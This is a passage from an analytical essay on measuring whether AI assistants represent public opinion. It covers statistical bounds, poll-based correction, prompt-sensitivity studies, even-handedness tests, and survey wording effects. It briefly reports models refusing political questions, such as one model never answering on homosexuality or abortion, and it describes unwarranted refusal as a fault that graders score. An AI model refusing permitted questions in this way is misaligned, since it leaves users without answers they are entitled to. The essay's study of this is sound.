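Suppose that the stand-in is on average 0.10 from people, about as close as the best SubPOP model came, and that the assistant is on average 0.14 from the stand-in. Wasserstein distance and total variation distance both obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. With A for the assistant's answers, S for the stand-in's and P for people's,

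|d(A, S) − d(S, P)| ≤ d(A, P) ≤ d(A, S) + d(S, P).

The assistant is therefore somewhere between 0.04 and 0.24 from people. KL divergence doesn't obey the inequality, so it gives no such bound.

An assistant's distance from people can fall at either end of the range. Suppose that 50% of people would answer yes to a question and the stand-in predicts 60%. An assistant that says yes 74% of the time and one that says yes 46% of the time are both 0.14 from the prediction, but the first is 0.24 from people and the second is 0.04. A new version of an assistant can also seem to improve while moving away from people. If it goes from 50% yes to 55%, its distance from the prediction halves from 0.10 to 0.05, but its distance from people grows from 0 to 0.05.

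The 0.10 error was measured on questions that had poll results. The error may well be larger on unpolled questions, which are the reason for using a stand-in, and a developer could not tell from the score. If the developer also trained the assistant on the same stand-in's predictions, the assistant will score well even where those predictions are wrong.

Even when the distance is small, the predicted most popular answer can be wrong. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) simulated survey respondents by giving personas to Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one OpinionQA question, 53% of people preferred one statement and 46% the other, while the simulated respondents split 45% to 54%. The total variation distance was only 0.08, but the simulation predicted the wrong majority answer. On a question about spending on big cities, the simulation ranked the three answers correctly but gave 98%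 to the one that 58% of people chose. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant sides with the majority therefore has to check separately whether the top answers match.

### Correcting the score with real polls

The developer can narrow the range by polling people on a random subset of the questions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the general method, which combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For question i, let f_i be the assistant's distance from the stand-in's prediction and Y_i its distance from the real poll result. With N questions in all, of which n have polls, the corrected average is

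(1/N) Σ_all f_i + (1/n) Σ_polled (Y_i − f_i).

The first sum is the uncorrected score, and the second estimates how far the stand-in has biased it. Suppose that the developer has 1,000 questions, polls people on 100 of them and gets these averages:

| Assistant's average distance | All 1,000 questions | The 100 polled questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the stand-in | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| From people | Unknown | 0.17 |

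On the polled questions, the opinion model made the assistant look 0.04 closer to people than it was. Adding this to the overall score of 0.14 gives 0.18.

The precision of this estimate depends on how much the difference Y_i − f_i varies between questions. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.05. If these 1,000 questions are the only ones the developer cares about, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[(1 − 100/1,000) × 0.05² / 100] ≈ 0.009,

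so the assistant is probably between 0.171 and 0.189 from people, a much tighter range than 0.04 to 0.24. The developer could also ignore the stand-in and average the 100 polled distances. If those have a standard deviation of 0.08, the result is 0.17 with a margin of 0.015, and it would take about 220 polls to bring the margin down to 0.009.

A bad stand-in can make the estimate less precise than the polls alone, because subtracting f_i then adds noise. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, address this by multiplying every f_i by a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the polls.

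The gains from correction vary widely in practice. When Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of image classifiers, correction helped as much as having about 50% more labelled images. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a theoretical result that when an AI judge is only as accurate as the model it judges, correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed. That result concerns right and wrong answers, so it may not apply to opinion distributions.

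The gains from predicting survey answers have been smaller. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, show that a predictor that explains a share R² of the variation makes n responses as useful as about n / (1 − R²) responses, so an R² of 0.10 is as useful as having 11% more respondents. Across 83 outcomes in two large American surveys, they found gains of about 7% to 12% from conventional statistical predictors and smaller gains from language models. The 1,000-question example assumes the equivalent of an R² of 0.61, which may be optimistic.

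*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo et al., 2025) tested the correction on models fine-tuned on SubPOP. With 100 human answers per question, the average error in the estimated mean fell from 86% to 3.5%. One question about calorie intake, unlike anything in SubPOP, accounts for much of the 86%, but the uncorrected errors on two Pew questions were still 45% and 33%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the human answers, since the model's predictions added less than 2% to the effective sample size. Giving the predictions full weight (λ = 1) reduced it by 43%.

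Both of these studies corrected for differences between respondents on a single question. Krsteski and colleagues also asked the SubPOP models to answer as individuals, which is harder than predicting how a group's answers divide. A developer who corrects for differences between questions instead needs the stand-in to show on which questions the assistant is far from the public. The stand-in might be better at this, but neither study tested it.

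The correction has other limits:

- The developer has to choose the polled questions at random. Reusing old polls would be cheaper, but pollsters favour prominent topics, on which a stand-in has probably seen more text.
- It corrects the average, not the result for any particular question or topic. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to seven subgroups, the error fell for six of them but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.
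- Each poll needs enough respondents, because sampling noise adds to the measured distance.

A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how many human responses to use for fine-tuning the opinion model and how many for correcting its estimates. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 responses between the two, the error was lowest with 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction.

### What the assistant says and what it would choose

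Polling people doesn't correct errors in measuring the assistant, because the same record of its answers goes into both Y_i and f_i. The assistant is hard to measure partly because it has more than one answer distribution. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the percentages that models write when asked for a distribution with the probabilities they assign to the answer letters. They gave three open models World Values Survey questions without naming any group. The most likely answer differed between the two distributions on 32% of questions for Qwen2.5-72B, 39% for Llama-3.1-70B and 44% for OLMo-3.1-32B.

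The models also differed from people in how evenly they spread probability across the answers. On a scale where 0 means that all the probability is on one answer and 1 means that it is spread evenly, human answers averaged 0.77. The models' stated percentages were a little more even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and their letter probabilities were far more concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. Of the 66 countries and regions in the survey, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo's stated opinions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians divide almost evenly on many questions, so a model that gives similar percentages to every answer resembles them.

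Liu and colleagues interpret the stated percentages as the model's knowledge of people's opinions and the letter probabilities as how it would behave. To get the percentages, they prompt the model to draw on its understanding of how humans may respond, so a model can score well on them and still behave one-sidedly. For example, an assistant might correctly state that 55% of Americans want marijuana legal for all uses and 11% want it illegal, yet pick "illegal" every time someone asks for its own answer.

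One proposal is to take a weighted average of the stated distribution and the letter probabilities, which keeps most of the stated shape but usually has the same top answer as the letter probabilities. When six models answered as members of particular groups, averaging raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the total variation distance from people's answers, from 0.288 to 0.338. The same kind of averaging moved Mongolia from second place to tenth in OLMo's ranking.

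The averaged distribution may be useful for simulating a population but is less suitable for testing an assistant, because users never see it. The developer should measure whatever the assistant is supposed to do. If it is supposed to report how opinion divides, the developer should compare the percentages it states with the public's. If it is supposed to give each answer as often as the public does, the developer should ask it the question many times, with the settings users get, and count the answers.

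### Results that depend on the test

Small changes to a test can alter its result. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models and measured the mean squared difference between their average answers and those of people in several countries. Between countries, this difference ranged from 0.009 for the United States and the United Kingdom to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. When Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model reasoned before answering and chose each token by random sampling, its difference from the United States was 0.022, about the same as another Western country's. When it always chose the most likely token instead, the difference was 0.188, larger than between any two of the countries.

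Asking Mistral's model to reason brought its answers closer to Americans' under random sampling but moved them further away under the other setting. The version that matched Americans best on individual questions had correlations between its answers that were much less human. Libovický recommends letting the model reason and drawing dozens of samples, which is also closer to how people use assistants.

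The format of the options also affects a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options or had the models answer with a number instead of the full text. These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on the same scale.

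Leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear to hold an opinion that it doesn't otherwise express. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it appeared to value some nationalities above others. When they added "no preference", it chose that option every time. People's answers also depend on wording and order, but there is no reason to expect the same changes to affect people and models equally. The developer therefore can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

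Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to separate such noise from real differences between models. They asked twelve models ten survey questions and calculated, for each model and question,

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

The ratio compares noise with the spread between models, where noise is the standard deviation between repeated runs plus the standard deviation between differently worded prompts. It exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 valid combinations, including six of GPT-4o's ten questions. Adding the two standard deviations makes the test strict, because independent sources of noise partly cancel, so some of the 49 would pass a more lenient test. Still, changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of world cultures, a distance comparable to that between countries.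 Another model moved by only 0.11.

Two of the twelve models refused so many questions that Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place them on the map. Llama 3.1 8B never answered whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified. Dropping refused questions bases an assistant's score only on the subjects it answers questions about, which are probably the less divisive ones. Counting refusals as answers may make the assistant look unrepresentative because of its caution. Reporting refusals separately is better, as is giving the range of scores over several reasonable prompts and formats.

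A developer shouldn't assume that a more capable model gives stable answers. Khan and colleagues tested some of the strongest models of their time, and GPT-4o failed Nguyen and Ahmad's test more often than not. Many of the models in these studies are small or old, though, and current assistants may give more stable answers.

### From multiple choice to conversation

The survey test is useful only if the option an assistant picks indicates how it talks to users, and there is little direct evidence that it does. Libovický notes that critics have found models' survey answers inconsistent with what they write freely. Jo saw no change in open-ended opinions after survey training. Nie and colleagues found modest shifts, but they also measured them with fixed options.

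Khan and colleagues also tried a task that resembles real use, having models rate cover letters that expressed different cultural values. The results were no more stable. Having the model explain its reasoning first significantly changed its ratings on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did asking it to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Replacing questionnaires with a more realistic task therefore doesn't by itself make the measurement reliable.

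A developer could ask an assistant the same open questions many times, classify each response by the survey option it supports, and compare the resulting shares with the opinion model's prediction. This would test the behaviour that users see, but many responses would fit none of the options. For example, an assistant asked about marijuana may describe several positions without choosing one. A multiple-choice test forces it to choose, which it would rarely do in conversation.

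### Even-handedness as a rival standard

The major AI companies mostly test whether an assistant treats opposing views equally, however many people hold them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the model being tested had engaged with both requests in similar depth and with equally strong evidence. A model gets a low score if it gives one side three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points.

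Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In the same test, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments most often (46%), and Llama 4 refused most often (9%). Newer models have since replaced all of these, but Anthropic reported on political even-handedness again in a later system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.

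OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) rejects multiple-choice tests because they cover too little of everyday use. OpenAI instead wrote roughly 500 open-ended prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model graded responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. The models did well on neutral prompts and worse on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts increased bias the most.

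OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of how often political conversations are biased.

The two standards can give opposite verdicts on the same assistant. Leaving out the 1% who gave no answer to Pew's marijuana question, three simple assistants would do as follows:

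| Assistant's behaviour | Total variation distance from the public | Even-handedness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States one position as its own, in proportion to public support | 0 | Poor |
| Presents all three equally, and picks each a third of the time if forced to choose | 0.22 | Good |
| Always argues for full legalisation | 0.44 | Poor |

The proportional assistant scores perfectly on representativeness, but it gives its own political opinion in every conversation, which OpenAI's test penalises. The balanced assistant looks halfway to completely one-sided only because it treats a view held by 11% of people the same as one held by 55%.

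Anthropic argues that an assistant should be even-handed because it should help people form their own judgments, and arguing more persuasively for one side fails to respect their independence. This seems right for most conversations. If someone wants help defending an unpopular position, the assistant should not write a weaker argument because few people hold it. Even-handedness also doesn't require an estimate of public opinion, so it avoids the opinion model's errors and the need to choose a reference population.

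Testing for equal treatment requires somebody to decide which views deserve it. OpenAI drew many of its topics from the platforms of the main American parties, and Anthropic focused on current American politics. An assistant could pass both tests while ignoring positions that neither party holds. Equal treatment can also lead to false balance where the evidence favours one side, so Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy, and wants the assistant to make the best case for "most viewpoints" rather than all.

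The grading depends on judgment too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness ratings, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. But models that agree may share a bias. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed although one of them hadn't engaged with the request.

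The public-opinion standard has the advantage of comparing the assistant with something outside the AI industry that critics can check. It can also detect a lean that paired requests miss, since an assistant might write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one side whenever a task forces a choice, such as ranking policy proposals. Closeness to public opinion is the better test for a tool that reports or simulates opinion.

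For a general assistant, predicted opinion may be more useful for designing an even-handedness test than for replacing it. Anthropic gave all its topics equal weight but suggests that an ideal evaluation might weight them by current public opinion or another measure of their importance. An opinion model could help set those weights and identify positions that have substantial support but that no party backs. Prediction errors would matter less in this role. Predicting 30% support for a position when the true figure is 40% would change what the test covers only if the developer's cut-off for including positions fell between the two, and a real poll could settle those few cases.

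## What survey answers reveal about people's values

At best, a survey-trained opinion model predicts what people would tell a pollster. If those answers are a poor guide to what people value, even a perfect prediction of them is no better, and correcting the model against real polls won't help. Political scientists have worried about this problem with surveys since the 1960s.

### Opinions that may not exist

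Around 1980 George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had made up. A third of them took a firm position, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati notice about a magazine article on polling. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions". When interviewers explicitly offered people the option of having no opinion, only about one in ten still gave an opinion.

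A model fine-tuned on the first version of that poll would learn how that third of respondents split. Nobody would want an assistant to rely on the model's prediction, but Bishop's result raises the question of how many answers to real questions also reflect no real opinion.

Philip Converse argued in 1964 that a great many survey answers are more or less random. He used repeated interviews with the same Americans over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Answers from the first interview also predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have predicted the third better. Converse concluded that some people have a firm opinion on a given question,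 while the rest have none and answer more or less at random. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. This account fitted the data almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power, and somewhat less well for the other questions.

Suppose that everyone either has a firm opinion or answers at random, and that 65% of people give the same answer when asked a typical two-option question twice. If a share s has a firm opinion, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.65, so s is only 0.30. If those people divide 80/20 and the other 70% split evenly, the survey result is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59% on one side and 41% on the other. A stand-in trained on this result would treat the random answers as disagreement. An assistant that answered in proportion would voice the minority view 41% of the time, about twice the 20% share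 it has among people with a firm opinion.

### Answers that depend on what comes to mind

Converse's critics replied that people do have stable attitudes, and that vaguely worded questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, found both accounts incomplete. They agreed that answers are unstable. When interviewers repeated typical questions after six months, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. The critics could not say what the "measurement error" consisted of, although it made up half or more of the variation in answers, and Converse had no measure of how firm an opinion is apart from how stable the answers are.

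In Zaller and Feldman's theory, most people have reasons, called considerations, for both sides of most issues. A survey question brings some of these to mind, especially any that the questionnaire or recent events have made prominent, and people base their answers on those. Zaller and Feldman give the example of a man whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about whether the government should guarantee everyone an income. He thought the rich mostly didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work, and these conflicting opinions left him unable to decide.

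A simple model shows how this produces both unstable answers and wording effects. Suppose someone has six considerations in favour of a rule and four against, all equally likely to come to mind, and answers based on whichever comes to mind first. They will support the rule 60% of the time, and they will give the same answer in two interviews with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a new wording makes each opposing consideration twice as likely to come to mind as each supporting one, the chance of support falls to 6 / (6 + 8) = 43%, although the person's knowledge and values haven't changed.

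Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, had earlier looked for such conflict directly. They interviewed 457 Americans in May and 360 of them again in June about three policies, including a guaranteed standard of living. Half of the sample had to say what came to mind before answering, and they made about four relevant comments per issue. Roughly 40% of respondents gave reasons on both sides within a single interview, and about two-thirds did so across the two. Some of this ambivalence may come from the method, since people asked for thoughts on both options will probably find some.

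Ambivalence creates a problem for stand-ins that better prediction can't solve. If 60% of people favour a rule in a poll, 60% may firmly support it and 40% firmly oppose it, or everyone may be torn and lean slightly in favour. SubPOP's training target would be the same in both cases, but an assistant should probably behave differently in each. People with firm views may want a good statement of their own side, while people who are torn may want help weighing the considerations. PLURAL's method turns each answer into one-sided advice, which suits only people with firm views.

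People hold some opinions more firmly. Zaller later wrote that his 1992 book on mass opinion had neglected attitudes that political elites do little to shape, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. Leaders sometimes leave these attitudes alone even when they would like to change them.

### The same issue in different words

Pollsters test the effect of wording by giving two versions of a question to random halves of a sample. Any large difference between the halves' answers must then come from the wording. The same method works for testing the effect of question order.

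| Subject | One version | Other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public speeches against democracy, published 1941 | 54% would "forbid" them | 75% would "not allow" them |
| Marriage between Black and white people, 1989 | 19% say the law should "forbid" it | 32% say the law should not "allow" it |
| Speech by an admitted communist, 1989 | 34% would "forbid" it | 35% would "not allow" it |
| Letting communist reporters into the US, 1948 | 37% agree when asked this first | 73% agree after a question about American reporters in Russia |
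| Speech against religion, 1974 | 65.8% would let the person speak | 71.7% would allow "the freedom to speak" |
| Government spending, 2018 | 23.6% say too little goes on "welfare" | 73.2% say too little goes on "assistance to the poor" |

The first three results come from *Forbid Or Allow?* by Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News. Forbidding something and not allowing it are logically the same, but "forbid" is a harsh word and "allow" can suggest approval, so people without strong views may avoid both. Frankovic also points out that differences of ten points or more are the exception. The question about a communist speaker shows that even the best-known wording effect can disappear.

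The forbid/allow effect has replicated well, unlike many psychology experiments. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that another team found it in 36 samples from ten countries. The effect of asking about American reporters first was less reliable. It was statistically significant in only 36% of that team's attempts, though it was clear when they combined all the samples.

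Silber and colleagues repeated the "freedom" experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. Adding the word increased support for letting the person speak in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. The researchers used survey data and the words of national anthems to estimate how much each country values freedom, and found the effect only where freedom was a prominent value. Anthems are an indirect measure, but the finding that the word's effect differs between countries doesn't depend on them. If a word changes answers in one country but not another, the measured gap between the two depends on whether the question contains that word. A stand-in trained on international surveys would learn that gap as a difference in opinion.

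Wording effects can reflect people's values, not only confusion. Americans who respond to the word "freedom" are probably responding to something they care about. The same may be true of people who are first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, since this reminds them of fairness. Zaller and Feldman note that such effects also occur among politically sophisticated people, so a developer can't avoid them by surveying only well-informed people.

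### From two wordings to two assistants

The largest difference in the table comes from the General Social Survey, which asks whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on various things. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) compared two wordings of each of 11 of these questions, using about 29,300 interviews. On average, the share who said "too little" was 43.7 percentage points higher for "assistance to the poor" than for "welfare".

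Suppose a developer fine-tunes one opinion model on the "welfare" question and another on the "assistance to the poor" question, using the 2018 results in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) as the target distributions. The developer then trains an assistant on each model's predictions, with predicted support as the reward and β = 0.1. Before this training, the assistant is equally likely to give each answer. Each opinion model predicts the answers to its own question perfectly.

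| | Too little (%) | About right (%) | Too much (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey answers about "welfare" | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.9 |
| Assistant trained on them | 10.3 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| Survey answers about "assistance to the poor" | 73.2 | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| Assistant trained on them | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first assistant says that the government spends too little in one conversation out of ten, and the second says so in almost all of them. Both developers could truthfully claim to have trained on the opinions of a representative sample of Americans, but each developer's choice of questionnaire also determined what its assistant says about poverty.

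An assistant that answers in proportion to the survey would amplify nothing, but it would still inherit the difference. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of survey answers is

½ × (|0.236 − 0.732| + |0.612 − 0.929|) ≈ 0.41,

where the second pair of numbers adds up the first two answers. This is more than four times the average error of the best SubPOP model. It is also more than twice the distance between Republicans and Democrats on marijuana, which is about 0.17. In this case, who answers the question matters less than which words the pollster uses.

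A developer could train a single model on questions about both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" without contradiction, because SubPOP's prompts include the exact wording. But when a user asks something else, such as whether the government should do more for unemployed single parents, the model has to treat the question as more like one wording or the other. If the training data contain only one of them, the pollster has in effect already made that choice. The General Social Survey has asked about "welfare" since 1973 but about "assistance to the poor" only since 1984, so a developer who kept only the longest-running version of each question would get the harsher answers.

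A more charitable reading is that the respondents are consistent and are answering two different questions. Smith and Son suggest that people like the idea of helping those with low incomes but that many consider welfare a failed programme. If so, a developer would be wrong to treat either answer as the public's general view about helping the poor.

Most of the other questions are much less sensitive to wording. In Smith's comparison, the median difference across the 11 spending areas was about 4 points. For space, defence, foreign aid, health and the environment, the difference was under 1.5 points, so either wording would produce nearly the same assistant. But "solving the problems of the big cities" attracted 26.3 points more support than "assistance to big cities", and "halting the rising crime rate" 10.2 points more than "law enforcement". A developer who has only one version of a question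 can't tell from the results whether rewording it would change the answers a lot, as with welfare, or very little, as with space.

### Whether the errors cancel out

In the best-known defence of opinion polls, *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro accepted that individual answers are unstable. They argued that collective opinion is nevertheless steady and usually changes for understandable reasons, because random errors cancel in a large sample. This matters for stand-in models because they mostly predict how groups divide and don't need to predict any one person's answer.

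Zaller and Feldman's data support the point. In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same 831 people whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. Only about half gave the same answer both times. But the overall share in favour of cooperation went from about 41% to 43%, and the share in favour of a tougher line from about 33% to 29%. Random wavering produces this pattern. If 1,000 people each say yes with a probability of 60%, two polls of them will usually differ by no more than about 4 points, even though nearly half change their answers.

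Collective opinion can also be steady for decades. Between 1989 and 2018, the share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that the country spends too little on education stayed between 70.7% and 77.2%. When opinion changes, the reason is often obvious. The share who wanted more spending on health fell from 76.2% in 2008 to 60.3% in 2010, which Smith and Son connect with the passage of Barack Obama's health care law that March. If people had no real opinions on health spending, their answers probably would not have shifted together like this.

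However, cancellation helps only with errors that push different people in different directions, and a wording effect pushes most people the same way. The gap between the "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" wordings was at least 38 points in all 15 surveys that Smith examined, so each wording gives a steady result that is far from the other's. A larger sample would reduce sampling error but not this gap.

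Random errors don't fully cancel either when the target is a distribution. In the earlier example of non-attitudes, asking a million people would still give 59/41, not the 80/20 split among those with opinions. A pollster can reduce this problem by offering a "no opinion" option, as the experiments on invented laws show. A developer training on the results would then have to keep "no opinion" as a separate answer. Dropping the people who chose it and rescaling the rest would accurately show opinion among people who have one, but it would hide how few they are.

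#### Combining several questions

Researchers who want to measure a value, such as support for the welfare state, often average the answers to many related questions. If each question has reliability r, meaning that a share r of the variation in answers reflects real differences between people, the average of k similar questions has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With half of the variation due to error, one question has a reliability of 0.5, but ten together have a reliability of 0.91.

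The formula assumes that the questions measure the same thing and that their errors are independent. If all ten questions mention "welfare", they share an error that averaging doesn't remove. Converse's data also give reason to doubt that the questions measure the same thing. Answers to different questions about domestic policy were fairly strongly associated among members of the political elite, with an average coefficient of 0.53, compared with 0.23 among the general public. Many people may have no single attitude underlying their answers on these issues, or they may have one that their answers are too noisy to reveal.

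Scales are probably more useful for checking a stand-in than for training an assistant. A developer could trust a prediction more if it agreed with the group's answers to several related questions. But to train an assistant, somebody has to work out what a score of 3.8 out of 5 for economic egalitarianism implies for how it should answer a question about housing benefit.

#### Averaging or modelling the wordings

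A developer could also average across wordings. For the two spending questions, this gives about 48% "too little", 29% "about right" and 23% "too much", which doesn't match the answers to either question. The average also depends on which wordings the developer includes. If the developer added "caring for the poor" and people answered it as they do "assistance to the poor", the share for "too little" would rise to 57%. Averaging makes sense for trivial variations, such as the order of the options, but not when the wordings make people think of different things.

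A better approach is to treat the wording as another input, so that the model predicts each group's answers to each wording and the developer can see the range. If the predicted share stays between 70% and 75% across wordings, the developer can use it with some confidence. If it ranges from 24% to 73%, an assistant shouldn't claim that the public wants more or less spending. It could instead explain that people want to help the poor but dislike welfare programmes, which is more informative than any single percentage.

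This works only if the model reacts to wording as people do. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. The researchers had three prompted models answer ten questions from the American National Election Studies in the roles of 5,441 invented respondents. The models tended to overstate support for socially approved positions. When the questions were reworded in more neutral terms and asked what "this respondent" would think, two of the three models came closer to the real survey results. Most of the average gains varied too much from question to question to suggest that they would extend to other questions, and urging the models to be sincere had no consistent effect.

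The experiment shows that rewording a prompt can improve a prediction, but it always compared predictions with people's answers to the original questions, so it didn't test whether models reproduce human wording effects. A developer could test this directly with the General Social Survey's paired questions by training a model on the standard version of each question, having it predict answers to the alternative, and checking whether the predictions show almost no difference for space and a very large one for welfare. The welfare result is famous, though, and is probably in the language model's training data, so less well-known pairs would make a fairer test.

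#### Raters have the same problem

Defenders of survey data can also point out that ordinary preference training relies on human judgments. Raters may choose differently depending on whether a developer asks which response is more helpful, which is more honest, or which they would rather receive. If Zaller and Feldman are right that people answer survey questions from whatever comes to mind, raters must do the same when comparing two responses about abortion or taxes.

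This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that raters reveal people's true values. But raters at least see the response they are judging, whereas someone who hears the word "welfare" in a telephone interview has to imagine the programme, the recipients and the cost. Survey wording, on the other hand, is public, and researchers have spent decades testing it. Developers could test their raters in the same way, by giving a random half of them different instructions. The reply puts surveys and raters on a more equal footing, but the answers from both still depend on framing.

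### Asking again after people have thought

If people's first answers are shallow, researchers can let them study the issue before they answer. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, puts questions to experts, and then answers the same questionnaire again. In 2019, more than 500 registered American voters did this over a long weekend in an event called America in One Room. Fishkin and his colleagues reported large changes in participants' policy opinions compared with a control group, with Democrats and Republicans moving closer together.

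In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the technology company Meta used the method to study views on AI assistants in a forum with people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its responses, or behave in human-like ways, as long as users were told. Conditions like these are useful to a developer, and answers to a yes-or-no survey question would not show them.

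Even brief reflection may make people's answers more consistent. In Zaller and Feldman's 1987 study, people had to talk about each issue as well as answer the question, and their answers were unusually consistent from May to June. The researchers suggest that both the discussion and the short gap between interviews helped.

If opinions change a lot during deliberation, a stand-in trained on ordinary polls predicts views that people would give up after a weekend's thought. But it isn't obvious that the later answers should replace them. Most citizens never take part in a deliberative poll, so an assistant trained on the results would reflect what the public might think under good conditions, and many members of the actual public would disagree with it. Deliberation also doesn't remove the effects of framing. An earlier question about American reporters in Russia made people twice as willing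 to admit communist reporters, and one about Soviet spying might well have had the opposite effect. Organisers of deliberative polls try to address this by having people from different sides check the briefing material, which makes the framing more defensible than a single pollster's, although someone still has to choose it.

Deliberative polls also cost much more than surveys. Far too few have been run to train a general opinion model, although their results could be used to check one. Some researchers propose simulating the discussion with language models, but simulated people may not change their minds for the same reasons as real ones.

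### Preferences and values

A more basic objection is that an assistant shouldn't aim at people's preferences at all, however carefully surveys measure them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel considers whether an AI system should follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, informed preferences or interests, or follow moral values. Preferences are a weak standard because people can want things that harm themselves or others, and because people in bad circumstances may learn to want less. Gabriel also doubts that anyone can settle which moral theory is true. He sees the task as finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair after reflection.

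Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people form preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, so a record of preferences leaves out those values and reasons. Some values may also be impossible to rank on a single scale. The researchers recommend that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake help negotiate those standards.

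Patients expect a doctor to be honest, competent and discreet, not to hold the average citizen's opinions about medicine or religion. People plausibly expect similar things of an AI assistant, and polls about welfare and marijuana are little evidence of those expectations. PLURAL's filter for prescriptive questions doesn't solve the problem, because a view about how one's neighbours should behave isn't a view about how an assistant should advise them.

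The objection is weaker against surveys that ask directly about the assistant's role. A pollster could ask whether an assistant should give its own opinion on abortion, or warn a user about a risky investment. A stand-in trained on the answers would predict the public's views about standards, which is roughly what negotiators would need to know. But it couldn't take part in the negotiation, and the answers could be as shallow and sensitive to wording as those in any other survey.

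### The moral graph

One attempt to get at values directly is Democratic Fine-Tuning, a process that the Meaning Alignment Institute developed with funding from OpenAI. *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial with 500 Americans, recruited through Prolific to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. The process takes each person 15 to 20 minutes and has four steps:

1. The participant reads a difficult question that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
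2. The participant tells a chatbot how ChatGPT should respond. The chatbot asks about their reasons, personal experiences and role models to find the value behind the answer. Someone who wants the girl to talk to a religious leader may turn out to care that she has wise mentors.
3. The chatbot writes this value on a card, which the participant can edit until it is right.
4. The participant reads short stories, written by a language model, about people who used to follow one value in a certain situation and now follow another. For each story, the participant says whether the person has become wiser.

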